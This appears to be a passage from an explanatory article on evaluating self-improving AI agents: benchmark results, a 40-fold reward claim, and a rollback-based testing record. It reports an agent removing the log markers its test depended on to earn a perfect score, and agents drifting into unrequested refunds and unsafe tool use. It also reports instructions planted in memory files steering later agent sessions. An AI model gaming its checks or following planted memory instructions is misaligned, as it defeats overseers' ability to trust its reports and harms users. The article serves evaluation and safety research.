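Zhao, Tu and colleagues built *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) to test agents over a long series of professional assignments. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix to the older version, checks its security and finally writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures. The agent keeps its memory through all 120 tasks, which always come in the same order.

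The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness. They tested each on the exam twice, once with a single submission per level and once with a second submission allowed after a failure and general feedback. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels in the first setting and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement was 5.3 points.

Those 5.3 points measure the combined value of feedback and a second try. The agent kept its memory in both runs, so they don't show how much it learned from earlier tasks. Zhao and colleagues say that measuring this would need a comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each task.

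One pattern in the results does look like learning. Among tasks that had passed level 1, the median share that also passed level 2 was 55% in the second setting. From level 4 to level 5, it was 80%. But the tasks that reach level 4 are a select group. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing any level, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent that learns nothing would show these pass rates:

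| Level | Pass rate among tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 88% |

The rise comes entirely from hard tasks dropping out. Zhao and colleagues say the same of their own figures, and add that the last step is typically based on only 14 tasks. The exam provides good evidence of how much long, connected work current agents can complete, but not yet of how much they learn along the way.

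The shop could make this mistake too if it followed only the customers who came back. Those whose first refund went badly may never return, so success with repeat customers would rise even if the agent stayed the same.

### Cognizant's 40-fold rise

*Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning*, an article the IT company Cognizant published in July 2026, reports one of the steepest learning curves so far. Over seven episodes, a group of agents running a simulated amusement park increased their reward almost 40-fold, from 12,121 to 483,019, with no change to the models' weights and no human help between episodes.

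In each of Cognizant's episodes, the agents play a full game of 100 simulated days and make one decision a day, such as building a ride or paying for research. A coordinator chooses among proposals from six specialists. After the episode, fixed software evaluates the decisions and rewrites the strategy notes that the agents read in the next episode.

The 40-fold figure compares the first episode with the seventh, with no control. Cognizant points out that model outputs vary and that a strong episode may be due to luck. An unlucky first episode would inflate the ratio just as much as a lucky last one.

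The size of the ratio also reflects the game. Profits buy rides, which earn further profits, so a small advantage can compound. An extra 3.8% of growth per day over 100 days amounts to a factor of 40. Parks in the game won't grow this evenly, but one good rule about when to pay for research could greatly increase the final reward. In the paper that introduced the game, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found that human experts outperformed AI agents by factors of 11.4 on the easy setting and 15.3 on the medium one. Large ratios are normal in this game, so a 40-fold rise in reward is not comparable to a 40-fold drop in a refund agent's failures.

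Two endpoints don't show the shape of the curve either. The reward could have grown by a factor of about 1.85 in each of six steps, or it could have jumped once and then stayed level.

Cognizant also reports that its system ranks first among AI systems on the game's leaderboard. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation, since the other published systems had the same chance of a lucky episode. The reported ranking supports the conclusion that the system played very well at least once, and makes it plausible that the notes helped. To estimate how much they helped, evaluators would need to run several sequences that each start with the original notes, run an equal number of episodes with unchanging notes, and test the final notes in parks with different random events.

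### What a rising score can hide

An average success rate can rise while the agent gets worse in ways that matter more. Suppose 2% of refund requests are fraudulent. Over several rounds, the agent's success rate on honest requests rises from 60% to 70%, but its refusal rate on fraudulent ones falls from 95% to 50%. Its average success rate rises from 60.7% to 69.6%. With 1,000 weekly requests, the agent goes from granting one fraudulent refund a week to granting ten.

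*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this kind of drift "misevolution". The study looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change: the model, memory, tools and workflow. It found problems even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memory, and agents that created and reused tools introduced security weaknesses. Both problems arose without an attack. In one example, a customer-service agent learns that refunds tend to please people and starts offering them when no one has asked. A shop that rewards good ratings might well record this change as progress.

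An agent that can edit code may also interfere with its own test. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. The check relied on markers in the log, and one agent earned a perfect score by removing them. In the main experiments, the researchers saw no sign of harmful behaviour. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and saved the history of every change. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated selection on it could make unsafe behaviour worse with each generation.

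Attacks can also persist through memory. Business Standard describes a July 2026 study, *Bad Memory*, which tested Claude Code and Codex with four models. The researchers found it difficult to get the agents to write malicious instructions into memory by showing them untrusted material, but instructions already in the memory files could influence later sessions. A safety test run only with an empty memory would miss this, so the shop has to test the agent with the memory it will use.

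Agents can also lose skills, so old tasks need a separate test to distinguish forgetting from narrower progress. When the Darwin Gödel Machine practised only on Python tasks, its final agent did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than an agent that had practised on all of them. It had not forgotten the other languages, because it still did much better on them than the starting agent.

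Costs are easier to see but are often missing from the curve. In the Continual Learning Exam, Claude Opus 5 passed 253 levels for $411 with one submission per level, and 286 levels for $721 with feedback and a second submission. The 33 extra levels cost about $9.40 each, compared with an average of $1.60 per level in the first run. For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra levels cost about $3.60 each. Success rates alone don't show whether the second submission is worth its price, which depends on the model.

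### A record for every round

The shop can catch most of these problems by saving a copy of the agent at the start and running it, unchanged, beside the current version in every round. The invented figures below cover three rounds.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh requests solved, current agent | 50% | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Fresh requests solved, frozen agent | 50% | 51% | 55% | 58% |
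| Gain over the frozen agent | 0 | 9 points | 12 points | 14 points |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 30% | 38% | 39% | 38% |
| Old requests solved | 98% | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Fraudulent requests refused | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Cost per solved request | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.16 | $0.25 |

The score in the first row rose by 22 points. The frozen agent also improved by 8 points, so the requests must have become easier or something outside the agent changed, such as the underlying model being updated. That leaves a real gain of 14 points, most of which came in round 1. The agent has become no more consistent since then. In round 3 it gained two more points but did worse on old requests and fraud.

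Each row needs its own set of requests. The fresh requests should be new in every round, so that no change to the agent could have been tuned to them. The old requests should stay the same, have checked answers, and include some from every earlier stage of learning. The fraud tests should include some that the agent's developers have never seen. There should also be many fraud tests, because it takes about 300 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 1%. The cost should include the search and failed attempts.

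Comparing the current agent with the frozen one shows the shop's total gain. To find out whether the agent has become better at improving itself, the shop needs the other kind of control, in which the original agent proposes the changes. The shop could give the original and current agents the same starting code and budget, let each improve the code, and compare the results on fresh requests. The shop would have to do this several times, but not in every round.

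The last entry in the record is the result of a rollback. Suppose the shop restores the agent from round 2 and repeats the tests. If fraud refusals return to about 94% and old requests to about 95%, the changes in round 3 probably caused the damage. If refusals stay near 81%, the cause is something the rollback didn't restore, such as a shared database, a leftover script or the model itself. Trying a rollback once before anything goes wrong is worthwhile, because it shows whether the saved version still runs.

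Rollback can also be part of the learning method. Ren and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which undoes a system's changes to itself unless a lasting increase in its rate of reward followed. They also describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. The shop should therefore record every lesson that staff delete and every prompt they correct between rounds, or improvements made by staff will look like the agent's own in the curve.
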